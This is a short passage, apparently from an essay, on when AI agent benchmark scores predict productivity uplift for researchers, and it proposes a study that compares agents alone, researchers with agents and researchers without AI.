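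A score would predict uplift well for work that a person would do anyway, if the benchmark's tasks closely resemble hers, its test is the one she would use, and the task takes little time to explain. Moving an existing program to a new programming language might qualify if the program already has thorough tests, because the old program is the specification and the person would run the same tests that a benchmark would. Choosing which experiment to run next meets almost none of these conditions. In particular, the person would have to explain years of context.

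Scores are probably a better guide to which of two models will help more than to how much either will help. If explaining and checking take the same time with both models, the formula gives a higher uplift for the one with the higher score on suitable tasks. The ranking can still reverse if one model's failures are much easier to repair, as with the agent that scored 20%.

The best check would be to measure agent scores and uplift on the same tasks. A company could take a random sample of its researchers' tasks and have each one done by an agent alone, by researchers working with the agent, and by researchers working without AI. Repeating this for several models would show whether scores and uplift rise together. METR's 18-task benchmark from its early-2025 trial came close to this design but was too small to settle the question. It would again be hard to recruit researchers to work without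 AI.
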